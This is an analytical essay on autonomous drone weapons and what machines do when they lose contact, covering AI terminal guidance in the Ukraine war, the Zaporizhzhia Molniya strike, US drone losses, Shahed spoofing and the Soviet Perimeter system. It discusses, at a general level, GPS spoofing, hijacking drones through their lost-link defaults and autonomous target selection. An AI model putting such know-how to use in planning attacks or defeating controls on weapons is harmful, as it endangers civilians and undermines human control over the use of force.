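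In June 2026, Defense One (2026) reported The Fourth Law's claim that its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit. This may not independently confirm the earlier CSIS figure, because The Fourth Law sells the module and its founder was among the people CSIS had interviewed.

Other developers were much less enthusiastic in 2025. In May, one who had tested such drones for almost two years told Ukrainian media that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said that the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, written in the war's fourth year, likewise found that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. By contrast, CSIS had reported an average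 lock-on distance of one kilometre in combat, and systems that could hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour.

The disagreement may come partly from grouping different aircraft together. The sceptical developer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but that it was hard to get quadcopters close enough to a target. Cameras also differ, and a maker is likely to quote the distance achieved with its best one.

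Software can also steer a drone away from the target that a person chose. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The drone failed to carry out its order, even though the order had not changed and nobody had hijacked the drone. This is a more basic failure of obedience than following an outdated order. A live link helps in such cases only if the pilot can take back control in time.

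The module is cheap enough to be worth buying even if it works much less well than CSIS's interviewees said. The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100. The materiel for one of Jajcay's sorties cost about $500, so at a 43% success rate his team spent about $1,160 per success. A $100 module would pay for itself if it raised that rate above 52%. Widespread purchases would therefore be good evidence of some benefit, but not of a fourfold one.

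### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine began by buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it produced that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was yet using such drones at scale. Both had struggled with machine vision and put their effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

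Reports from 2026 describe much wider use. In March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described flying the Bumblebee, a drone from Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software helps pick out a particular target, locks on and steers the drone to it, and the drone can work with or without a pilot. In July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous attack drones "pummeling Russian supply lines" and showed another Swift Beat model about to hit a van.

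By late October dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its software takes over for the last 500 metres, half the average lock-on distance in the CSIS study, even though the company has a strong interest in advertising a long distance. The shorter figure may be the distance at which the handover works dependably, or it may just reflect a cheap camera.

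Russia has made similar changes to larger drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed long-range attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system was on 19 June 2025. In 2026 Russia introduced the Geran-4, which Frontliner says can find and strike targets by itself.

These reports show that terminal guidance has moved well beyond trials. They do not include a success rate from an independent source or the share of all attacks that use terminal guidance.

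### Thirty-six seconds or twenty-four minutes

The controller gives up very little time for recall if software takes over near the target. Everything changes when the drone has no link from launch. At an illustrative 100 kilometres an hour, the time without recall is:

| Distance flown after the last possible order | Time without recall |
|---|---|
| 500 metres (handover in the Lupynis-10-TFL-1) | 18 seconds |
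| 1 kilometre (average lock-on in the CSIS study) | 36 seconds |
| 3 kilometres (autonomous range claimed for ZIR, another Ukrainian module) | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 40 kilometres (a flight with no link at all) | 24 minutes |

The 40-kilometre flight lasts 40 times as long as the one-kilometre approach, and the controller's chance of wanting the drone back rises almost in proportion. Suppose that reasons to call off an attack, such as a bus pulling up or a unit surrendering, arise at random about once in every ten hours of flight. The chance that at least one arises during a flight of *t* hours is then

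P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance that the controller would want to stop a drone is 0.1% over 36 seconds and 3.9% over 24 minutes. In 1,000 attacks, the controller would want to stop about one drone after lock-on in the first case and about 39 drones after launch in the second. The rate of once in ten hours is invented, but the ratio between the two cases stays close to 40 for any rate low enough to make such events rare.

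The real difference is probably larger, because the last human look at the target also comes earlier when the flight is programmed in advance. A pilot using terminal guidance sees the target on screen just before handing control to the drone, but someone programming a 40-kilometre flight may rely on a satellite picture or a scout's report that was already old at takeoff.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

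On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with waves of Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing type that can also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable. One drone, flying in a group of about six, headed for a petrol station, failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city, and concluded that no person was steering them. Many outlets then repeated the story, so the number of articles about the strike is a poor measure of how well established it is. The articles differ on how the three died. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener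 Ukraina* (2026) reported that the drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed them, while The Insider wrote that it exploded near the station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes how the investigators think the system worked. Before launch, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. In flight, the drone could stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Near its destination, the software was meant to choose the final target itself by looking for objects it had learned to recognise, in this case propane tanks.

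### From wreckage to conclusions

The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of six was transmitting radio signals. This first clue is good evidence that nobody was flying them by radio, but it does not by itself prove they were autonomous, since a fibre-optic drone would also have a camera and give off almost no radio signal.

Investigators also found that the drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A Jetson Orin can run target-selection software, but its presence does not prove that it was doing so. The German company Quantum Systems puts the same computer in reconnaissance drones it supplies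 to Ukraine and keeps human operators in charge of final decisions.

The contents of the computer are the best evidence for autonomous targeting. The module was not encrypted, and Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition code was still readable. The Ukrainian experts said that the terrain images showed how the drone could find its way, and that the code showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone piloted over a fibre-optic cable would have much less need for the images or the code.

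Some of this evidence depends on trusting one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Officials said some drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and that they had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. These accounts make it less likely that the claims come from misreading a single wreck, although the same government supplied all the examples.

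The evidence is strong that nobody could recall the drone, fairly strong that its software could choose among objects at the station, and weaker about what the software chose that day. The published findings describe what the drone had been trained to attack rather than what it did in its last seconds. The drone also hit a building before it reached any propane tank. Katola's headline links the deaths to the choice of target, but according to the investigators, the three people died because the drone failed to avoid an obstacle.

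A drone with ordinary terminal guidance could have hit the same wall, but its pilot would have been watching the station until shortly before impact and might have seen the people or chosen another approach. If the link was still working, the pilot could also have tried to steer away.

The Molniya does not fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon as clearly as the headlines suggest. If the Russian operator picked out the tanks at that one station, they might count as a specific group and the drone as semi-autonomous. If the operator gave it only a place and a class of object, the drone chose its own targets. The investigators' account fits the second possibility better.

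Nothing in the findings suggests that the drone disobeyed the people who launched it. The attack they apparently attempted with it was on a petrol station in a city. A controller who still wanted the attack at the moment of impact would have lost nothing by giving up the link, except perhaps accuracy. A controller who had second thoughts, however, could no longer have called off the attack to spare the people near the target.

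### Other reports of software choosing targets

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. There may well have been earlier cases. In May 2025, more than a year before the strike, a Ukrainian radio specialist described a Russian drone that reportedly found, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the final strike. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six, which would be roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. If the drone had no link, it could fly for up to 48 minutes without recall, given its reported maximum range of 80 kilometres and a speed of 100 kilometres an hour.

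Such attacks are hard to document. A drone without a link sends no video to a pilot, and a successful explosion may destroy the computer that held the recognition code, so investigators are most likely to learn about the drones that fail.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote that Russia had struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. These drones may only have been navigating by themselves, though some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. She reported analysts' warnings that Russia was using recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later strikes.

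The most far-reaching claim about Ukraine is that ten drones killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that operators switched the drones to a "Terminator mode" during a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI. The claim became public only in June 2026. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

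This is much weaker evidence than the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. The drone developer had a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do, but also some reason to keep quiet about a test that contradicts his government's position. CSIS stated in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but its interviewees could easily have been unaware of a secret trial with ten drones, or have preferred not to mention it.

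If the account is accurate, these drones went further than the Molniya because they attacked soldiers. The Russian software was looking for propane tanks, which don't move and look much alike. Software that attacks soldiers has to distinguish them from civilians, and also from soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot watching video can make such judgments, if not always well. Without a link, a commander who learned that the men below had surrendered could not have relayed this to the drones.

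### Interceptors

The case for leaving people out is stronger when the target is another drone. An interceptor has to catch something fast, often in little time, and its target has nobody aboard. Mistakes can still kill, since wreckage falls on whatever is underneath and the software might target a friendly aircraft. But the controller has little time to change their mind during a short chase, so being unable to recall the drone matters less than it does on a long flight towards a city.

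Even in Ukraine's air defence, humans were still involved in mid-2026. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reported in June that the country was turning to highly automated systems to stop more Shaheds, but that AI did only part of the work. The founder of The Fourth Law described to CSIS a plan to go further, with sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and take off on their own to destroy incoming FPV drones.

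### Ukraine's policy of human decision

Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported United Nations resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. CSIS found in 2025 that people made the decisions to attack and could override autonomous functions. Terminal guidance fits this policy as long as a person picks the target and the software only steers the drone to it.

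Small Wars Journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would outlaw the drones that dozens of Ukrainian units now fly. The ban presumably applies to the decision to attack, not to the steering, but Ukrainian law does little to settle this because, according to CSIS, neither legislation nor official policy defines "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system".

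The government's own tests are harder to reconcile with the policy. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reported. Nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. A government can test a weapon without fielding it, so Fedorov's statement does not strictly contradict the official position. But that distinction would matter little to the people attacked if the tests used live warheads against real targets. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it describes a clear breach of the policy, or at least an unannounced exception.

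Developers are also working on software that recognises people, and The Lowdown Blog named the Ukrainian company SkyFall among those quietly testing it. A pilot could still decide whether to attack a soldier the software has recognised. The same software could also supply targets to a drone that does not wait for a pilot, and the Bumblebee can reportedly already work without one.

The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the targets for its drones. In the same report, its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, explained that this kind of drone software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human, and he had told CSIS that his goal was guidance for fully autonomous flight. Human target selection describes how people use the drone in 2026. It is a rule that the owner could change, like the operator approval that Anduril requires for its Altius.

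Senior Ukrainians expect pressure to reduce human control over decisions to attack. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be fully or partly removed from decisions about whom to attack, according to Euromaidan Press. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy similarly warned that AI could be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, NPR reported.

Jamming explains much of that pressure. A pilot who must choose the target needs to see it, and wide-area jamming can cut off the view long before the drone gets within a kilometre. An army can respond by sending drones that choose their own targets. If it keeps its rule that a person must choose, it has to accept that a drone that loses contact before lock-on will not attack, and decide what the drone should do instead.

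## Accidents, captures and designs that show what machines do when contact is lost

Whoever sets a lost-contact default has to do so before launch, without knowing why contact will fail. A jammer, a broken radio, a hill and the death of the controller can all leave a machine with the same silent receiver. Designers can choose from six basic responses:

| Default | What it protects | What it gives away |
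|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | The machine, for another flight | The mission, and perhaps the position of the base |
| Loiter (circle and wait) | The chance to regain the link | Fuel, and safety from anyone who finds the circling machine |
| Land at once | People further along the route | The machine, to whoever holds the ground below |
| Self-destruct | Secrets on board | The machine, and possibly the safety of people nearby |
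| Continue the mission | The mission, against jamming | The power to recall the machine |
| Begin an attack | The ability to hit back after the controller's death | The controller's decision about whether to attack |

They can also combine these responses. A drone might circle for ten minutes to try to regain its link, then fly home, and land early if it runs short of fuel. Self-destruction can mean simply disarming, as some mines do after a set time. Whether a default is fail-safe depends partly on what the machine is doing. Continuing the mission is harmless for an unarmed aircraft taking photographs, but fail-deadly for a drone on its way to bomb a bridge.

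Returning to base, which seems the obvious choice for a large, expensive aircraft, is possible only if the engine, navigation and flight software keep working after the link has failed.

### American drones that did not come back

On the morning of 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force said it had lost "positive control", which Harwood explains in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Reaper flew on towards Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, wrote that repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram, and its crew shot the drone down with a missile before it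 reached the border.

The official statement, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), said vaguely that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9". The drone hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

None of these accounts describes what the Reaper was programmed to do when it lost contact. It may have been programmed to turn back and failed to do so, or it may have followed a setting that happened to send it toward the border. Either way, the Air Force could stop it only by sending a crewed aircraft, which was feasible for a single drone within reach of a fighter. A ruler who had also replaced the fighter pilots with machines would have needed a second unmanned aircraft with a working link. If hundreds of drones had failed at once, they could have overwhelmed an air force with or without pilots.

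The Air Force had already lost two Predators, a smaller type of drone, in similar circumstances that spring. One was carrying a Hellfire missile when it lost contact and crashed on 20 April, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The other disappeared on 13 May after losing the link that sent its data to the ground, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) states that nobody had found a crash site. A third Predator vanished in September 2017 after its satellite link failed, and investigators had too little evidence to explain why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

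A single fault that disables both the link and the aircraft could explain such losses. A failing power supply, for instance, could silence the radio and then bring the drone down, and no default would prevent that. But jamming leaves the drone in working order, so the default is much more likely to succeed.

The default response to lost contact can also fail by itself. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland when its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to the airfield and land if this happened. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said in a statement quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, the Fire Scout flew 23 miles north and northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.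 It was still about 40 miles from the city at that point, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy traced the wrong turn to a software anomaly and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action had combined with the software error.

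Software that handles lost contact runs rarely, and in unusual conditions, so its faults can stay hidden longer than faults in code that runs on every flight. The Navy recovered the Fire Scout because it had a second way to reach the aircraft. A spare control station is a good remedy for accidents, but it adds another route that a hijacker might try to use.

### The stealth drone in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran and the United States have given incompatible accounts of how Iran got it.

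The Iranian version comes mainly from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists first cut the drone's communication links, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system registered the location as its home base in Afghanistan. If this is true, the false signals let Iran use the drone's fail-safe default to capture it. Cutting the links would also have cut off the people most likely to notice that the drone was off course.

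American officials rejected the story. One told Fox News the claim was "ludicrous". SecurityWeek reported that General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service knew the cause and would not release it, but that Iran had nothing to do with it. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, also doubted the engineer's story.

The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) accepts that the spoofing story fits weaknesses described in Air Force documents, but objects that the RQ-170 was not programmed to land by itself at its home base when it lost contact. If so, a false position could have sent the drone to the wrong place, but something else must have brought it down there.

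Both governments had reason to mislead. Iran gained prestige from the story of a hijacking, and the United States would have been foolish to confirm a weakness in aircraft it was still flying. Planned demonstrations of spoofing can show whether such an attack is possible, but not whether one happened over Iran. The cause of the loss remains unproven, but the Americans clearly did not regain control, and the drone's default response to lost contact did not keep it out of Iranian hands.

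### A Russian drone shot down by its own side

Russia probably faced the same danger in October 2024. A video posted on the 5th appeared to show a Russian fighter shooting down an S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes. The drone had gone astray near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. The fighter was reportedly a Su-57, but Janes could not confirm the type from the video.

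Analysts told the BBC that Russia had most likely lost control of the S-70 drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the aircraft accompanying it had shot it down for safety. Janes judged that the footage and images appeared to show Russia using the S-70 on real missions, which fits poorly with the claim of a test flight. But a drone can malfunction on a combat mission too, so Janes's judgement is only weak evidence of jamming.

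Nobody has published what the S-70 was programmed to do by default when it lost contact, or explained what it did. The BBC suggests that the fighter's pilot may have been trying to restore contact as both aircraft flew into an area covered by Ukrainian air defences. The pilot then apparently destroyed the drone to prevent its capture. This only partly worked, because the wreckage fell on ground Ukrainian troops controlled.

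### Shaheds that flew the wrong way

Most of the Shahed attack drones that Russia launched in 2024 had no pilot. They flew to preset coordinates by satellite navigation, so Ukraine could not stop them by cutting a control link and instead sent them false positions.

A lost-contact default does little against false signals because the machine must detect a loss before the default can start. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Euronews (2024) that the Shaheds had a system to resist jamming, but that Ukraine's false signals got past it unnoticed. The drones continued their missions in the wrong direction, with no pilot watching who might have corrected them.

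On 26 November 2024 Russia launched 188 drones, then the largest drone attack of the war. United24 Media reported that Ukraine's defenders shot down 76 and diverted 95, about half of the total. In another attack 45% of the drones were "lost", compared with 22% in October, according to Institute for the Study of War figures in a separate United24 Media article.

Drones counted as "lost" include cheap decoys and some that may have broken down, so they were not necessarily all spoofed. The flights into Belarus are good evidence that many drones went badly off course, since Russia had little reason to send dozens of attack drones into an ally's airspace on purpose. A Belarusian monitoring group counted 38 on 24 and 25 November, and Belarus scrambled aircraft in response. Online.UA's *Over 350 "shaheeds" flew to Belarus during Russia's attacks on Ukraine* put the number since July at 351. It listed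 both navigation problems and electronic warfare among the possible causes, so the flights are weaker evidence of why the drones went off course.

The Institute for the Study of War wrote that Ukraine could make Shaheds land or push them into Russian or Belarusian airspace. That is close to hijacking, though a defender who falsifies a drone's position does not necessarily control where it comes down. The drone's warhead still works, so diverting it can shift the danger to people elsewhere. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* cites a British newspaper's report that by 2026 Russian jamming and spoofing had also diverted some of Ukraine's own drones towards Finland and the Baltic states.

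Russia responded to the spoofing by changing the drones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) attributes their improved navigation to 16-element antennas designed to resist interference. Russia also added cameras and modems, giving the drones a link they had previously lacked and letting operators adjust the route during flight. An operator can now notice a wrong position and, at least in principle, redirect the drone, but the link also gives Ukraine a new signal to jam.

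### Perimeter and retaliation after the leaders' deaths

Soviet nuclear planners worried that an American strike might kill the leadership before it could order a response. Their solution was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a system for launching the surviving missiles if the usual chain of command no longer existed.

Without such a system, the leaders would have had to decide very quickly whether to retaliate. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timetable in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviets would consider it confirmed only when radar also picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. Leaders who trusted a system that could retaliate after their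 deaths could wait to see whether the warning was real.

In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study, Barrett suggests that the most important audience for Perimeter may have been the Soviet generals, who needed enough confidence in retaliation to give up striking first or launching on a warning. This would explain why the Soviets kept the system secret, even though an automated threat can work as a commitment only if the enemy knows about it. Barrett also cites the view that Perimeter could be less dangerous than a policy of launching on warning. A fail-deadly default may therefore make a nuclear force safer overall if it replaces a hastier policy.

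*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of how the system worked, based on interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles, so the station could not order a launch before receiving it. Electronic devices would then monitor for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.

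If the devices detected both, the station would put together a launch order and send it to command rockets in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles away. These rockets carried transmitters and would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending the launch order directly to the missiles, which could fire without any action by their local crews.

Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described another check. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that, after detecting an explosion, the system would try to contact political and military leaders. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that the system would shut off if they answered. If they did not, authority to launch would pass to an officer in a bunker.

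Korobushin stressed that Perimeter was normally off and that the Soviets would activate it only in a crisis. The leadership therefore had to choose Perimeter's fail-deadly default while still in contact. He also described an opposite default in the same missile force. If enemy troops threatened to overrun the silos in a conventional war, the Soviets planned to blow up the silos and missiles rather than launch them.

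The best physical evidence for Perimeter is a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, one was a command rocket that relayed a launch order from space to the other, an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards Kamchatka. The test is strong evidence that the relay worked, but it did not show whether the sensors could recognise a nuclear attack, because the general staff started the exercise itself and there was no nuclear explosion near Moscow for the sensors to detect.

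### The people in the bunker

Korobushin told his American interviewer that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the launch without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader were dead and every command centre destroyed. But in 1993 the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave the same interviewer a different account, also published by Hines and colleagues. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, so it never entered service.

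David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, agreed with Surikov on the main point. In an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), he said that the Soviets drew up plans for a fully automatic system but thought it too risky. Instead, they put three or four duty officers with a checklist in a concrete globe deep underground. The officers had to establish whether the leadership had switched the system on, whether all contact with commanders was lost, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they could launch the command rockets.

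The evidence favours the account in which people remained part of the system. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin, however, had reason to make retaliation sound certain, because he was explaining to an American why a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been futile. The 1984 test fits either account, since the Soviets could have built the relay without the automatic trigger.

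It is less clear how much the officers could decide. Blair describes a small team needed for "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. Barrett describes an operator who makes the final decision but knows little beyond what the system's instruments show. If the officers only had to follow a checklist, they would have used little judgment. But the Soviets presumably kept them because they might hesitate when something looked wrong.

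Perimeter took thousands of missile crews out of the launch decision and left it to a few officers in one bunker. That made it harder for crews in the field to refuse an order and made the loyalty and good sense of those few officers far more important.

Barrett notes that Western analysts disagree about how fully the Soviets deployed the system. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives 1986 as its official introduction date and reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin adds that its characteristics and capabilities are unknown, and that reports of AI software at its centre are unconfirmed.

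The United States had a fail-deadly arrangement that relied more on people. Blair writes that, from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### When silence is a poor reason to strike

Perimeter's designers had good reason to require more than silence before a strike. Suppose a headquarters falls silent 100 times, 99 times because of jamming or faults and once because of a real attack on the leadership. A machine set to strike on silence alone would be wrong 99 times, even if it detected every silence perfectly, because harmless silences are so much more common than attacks.

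A second condition helps if it is much more common in real attacks than in harmless silences. Suppose that an explosion sensor gives a signal in 99% of real attacks and in 1% of harmless silences, and that a second sensor is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. These percentages are invented. In 10,000 silences, 100 of them caused by attacks, the results would be:

| Condition for striking | Strikes after real attacks | Mistaken strikes | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
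|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Silence and one sensor | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Silence and two sensors | 98 | 1 | 1% |

The general rule is:

odds of an attack after a signal = odds before it × (chance of the signal in an attack ÷ chance of the signal without one)

The odds start at 1 to 99. Each sensor multiplies them by 99, so one sensor makes them even and two make them 99 to 1. The extra conditions also make the system fail to respond to about two of the 100 real attacks.

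The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Sensors for light, pressure and radioactivity can together rule out an earthquake or a broken instrument, but all of them would respond to a nuclear bomb, whoever set it off. Barrett imagines terrorists exploding one near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The blast sets off the sensors and cuts the lines to headquarters. The officer in the bunker sees every condition met, although the United States has not attacked. More sensors of the same kind would not prevent this mistake, which an attack by a third country could also cause.

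Coincidences are much less worrying. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and that American satellites initially registered one over the Pacific in 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around Moscow covers about one sixteen-thousandth of the Earth's surface. If asteroids fall evenly, one that powerful will explode above the circle about once in 2,000 years. To meet Perimeter's conditions, it would also have to explode while the system was on and communications had failed.

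Switching the system on only in a crisis reduces the number of days on which it can make a mistake. It does not necessarily make a loss of contact better evidence of an attack, because overloaded lines and cyberattacks are also more likely in a crisis. Backup channels may help more. Ordinary faults are unlikely to cut many separate channels at once, so losing all of them is more alarming than losing one. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that a high state of alert may include activating reserve command centres and communication channels.

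How sure a designer needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, striking makes sense only if

p × harm of failing to respond > (1 − p) × harm of a mistaken strike

If the probability of a real attack is 1%, retaliating makes sense only if failing to respond would be at least 99 times as bad as striking by mistake. That is hard to believe of nuclear weapons, because a mistaken strike would probably start the war they were meant to prevent. A mistaken return to base usually wastes one sortie, so a drone can reasonably turn back on much weaker evidence.

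When a machine loses contact during an attack that a person ordered, continuing can be more likely than stopping to match what that person wants. If an FPV drone loses its link a few seconds from a tank, the cause is usually jamming, and the commander almost always still wants the tank destroyed. If the commander has changed their mind in only one of 100 such cases, a drone that continues will do what its controller wants in the other 99. Loss of contact alone gives very little evidence about whether a controller wants to start a war. A drone that was recently ordered to attack also has that order as evidence, though the order becomes weaker evidence as the flight gets longer.

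### How an enemy can use a known default

An enemy chooses when to jam, but the ratio of 99 to 1 is based on the assumption that jamming happens by chance. An enemy that knows what a machine does by default when it loses contact can cut the link whenever that response would be useful.

A drone that returns home when it loses contact can lead the enemy to its base, or fly to a false one if spoofing works. One that circles gives the enemy time to shoot it down, and one that lands may be easy to collect. If it destroys itself, the enemy needs only a jammer to get rid of it. Continuing the mission removes the reward for jamming the link, but the enemy can then move the target or spoof the drone's navigation without worrying that someone will call it back.

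A fail-deadly nuclear system can be deceived in two opposite ways. Someone who wanted two other countries to fight could try to imitate the signs of an attack. An actual attacker could try to forge signs that the leadership was still alive, so that the system never launched. Barrett concludes that a reliable Dead Hand would have to be "essentially immune to tampering or spoofing". Keeping it off the internet is not enough, since in 2008 a foreign intelligence service got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive.

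Keeping the default response secret offers some protection, but the controller's own side needs to know it. The Fire Scout was dangerous partly because it did not go where its operators expected. An enemy may also find the settings in captured machines, and one that jams a thousand identical drones can watch what they do. A designer could make the response vary at random, but then the controller would not know what to expect either.

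### The flights that nobody reports

Accident records cannot show how often defaults work, because the successes rarely make the news. The three Predators that vanished or crashed would mean a failure rate of 30% if there were ten serious losses of contact, but 0.03% if there were 10,000.

Even the loss of an aircraft can stay secret for months. The US Air Force lost a Reaper in Africa in June 2020, but the loss became public only with the release of its accident report in June 2021, according to Key.Aero's *USAF releases report into MQ-9A crash in Africa*. The accident report did not give the location. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes another Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023. The Air Force also kept that crash quiet until its investigators published their findings. They blamed the crew, not a lost link. Russia has published no comparable investigation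 of the S-70.

The incidents that become known are not a representative sample. The Reaper was about to cross a border, the Fire Scout flew towards a capital, and the RQ-170 ended up with a hostile government that wanted to show it off. A drone that lost contact over the sea and sank would attract much less attention. Investigators also seldom publish the default response to lost contact that the operators had set, so outsiders cannot tell whether a machine failed to follow its instructions or followed bad ones.

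## Controlled trials of links, guidance and stop commands

People who run a trial know how many attempts they made, so they can count uneventful successes as well as failures. But the published trials are small, and each covers only part of the problem, such as a navigation signal, a radio link or the last stretch of an attack.

### False positions at White Sands

On 19 June 2012, researchers led by Todd Humphreys showed at White Sands, New Mexico, that false GPS signals could divert a civilian drone. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents this as the first success of its kind. The team controlled the drone's course from about a kilometre away with a device that cost less than $1,000 to build, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). Department of Homeland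 Security officials, who had doubted that the technique would work, watched the demonstration.

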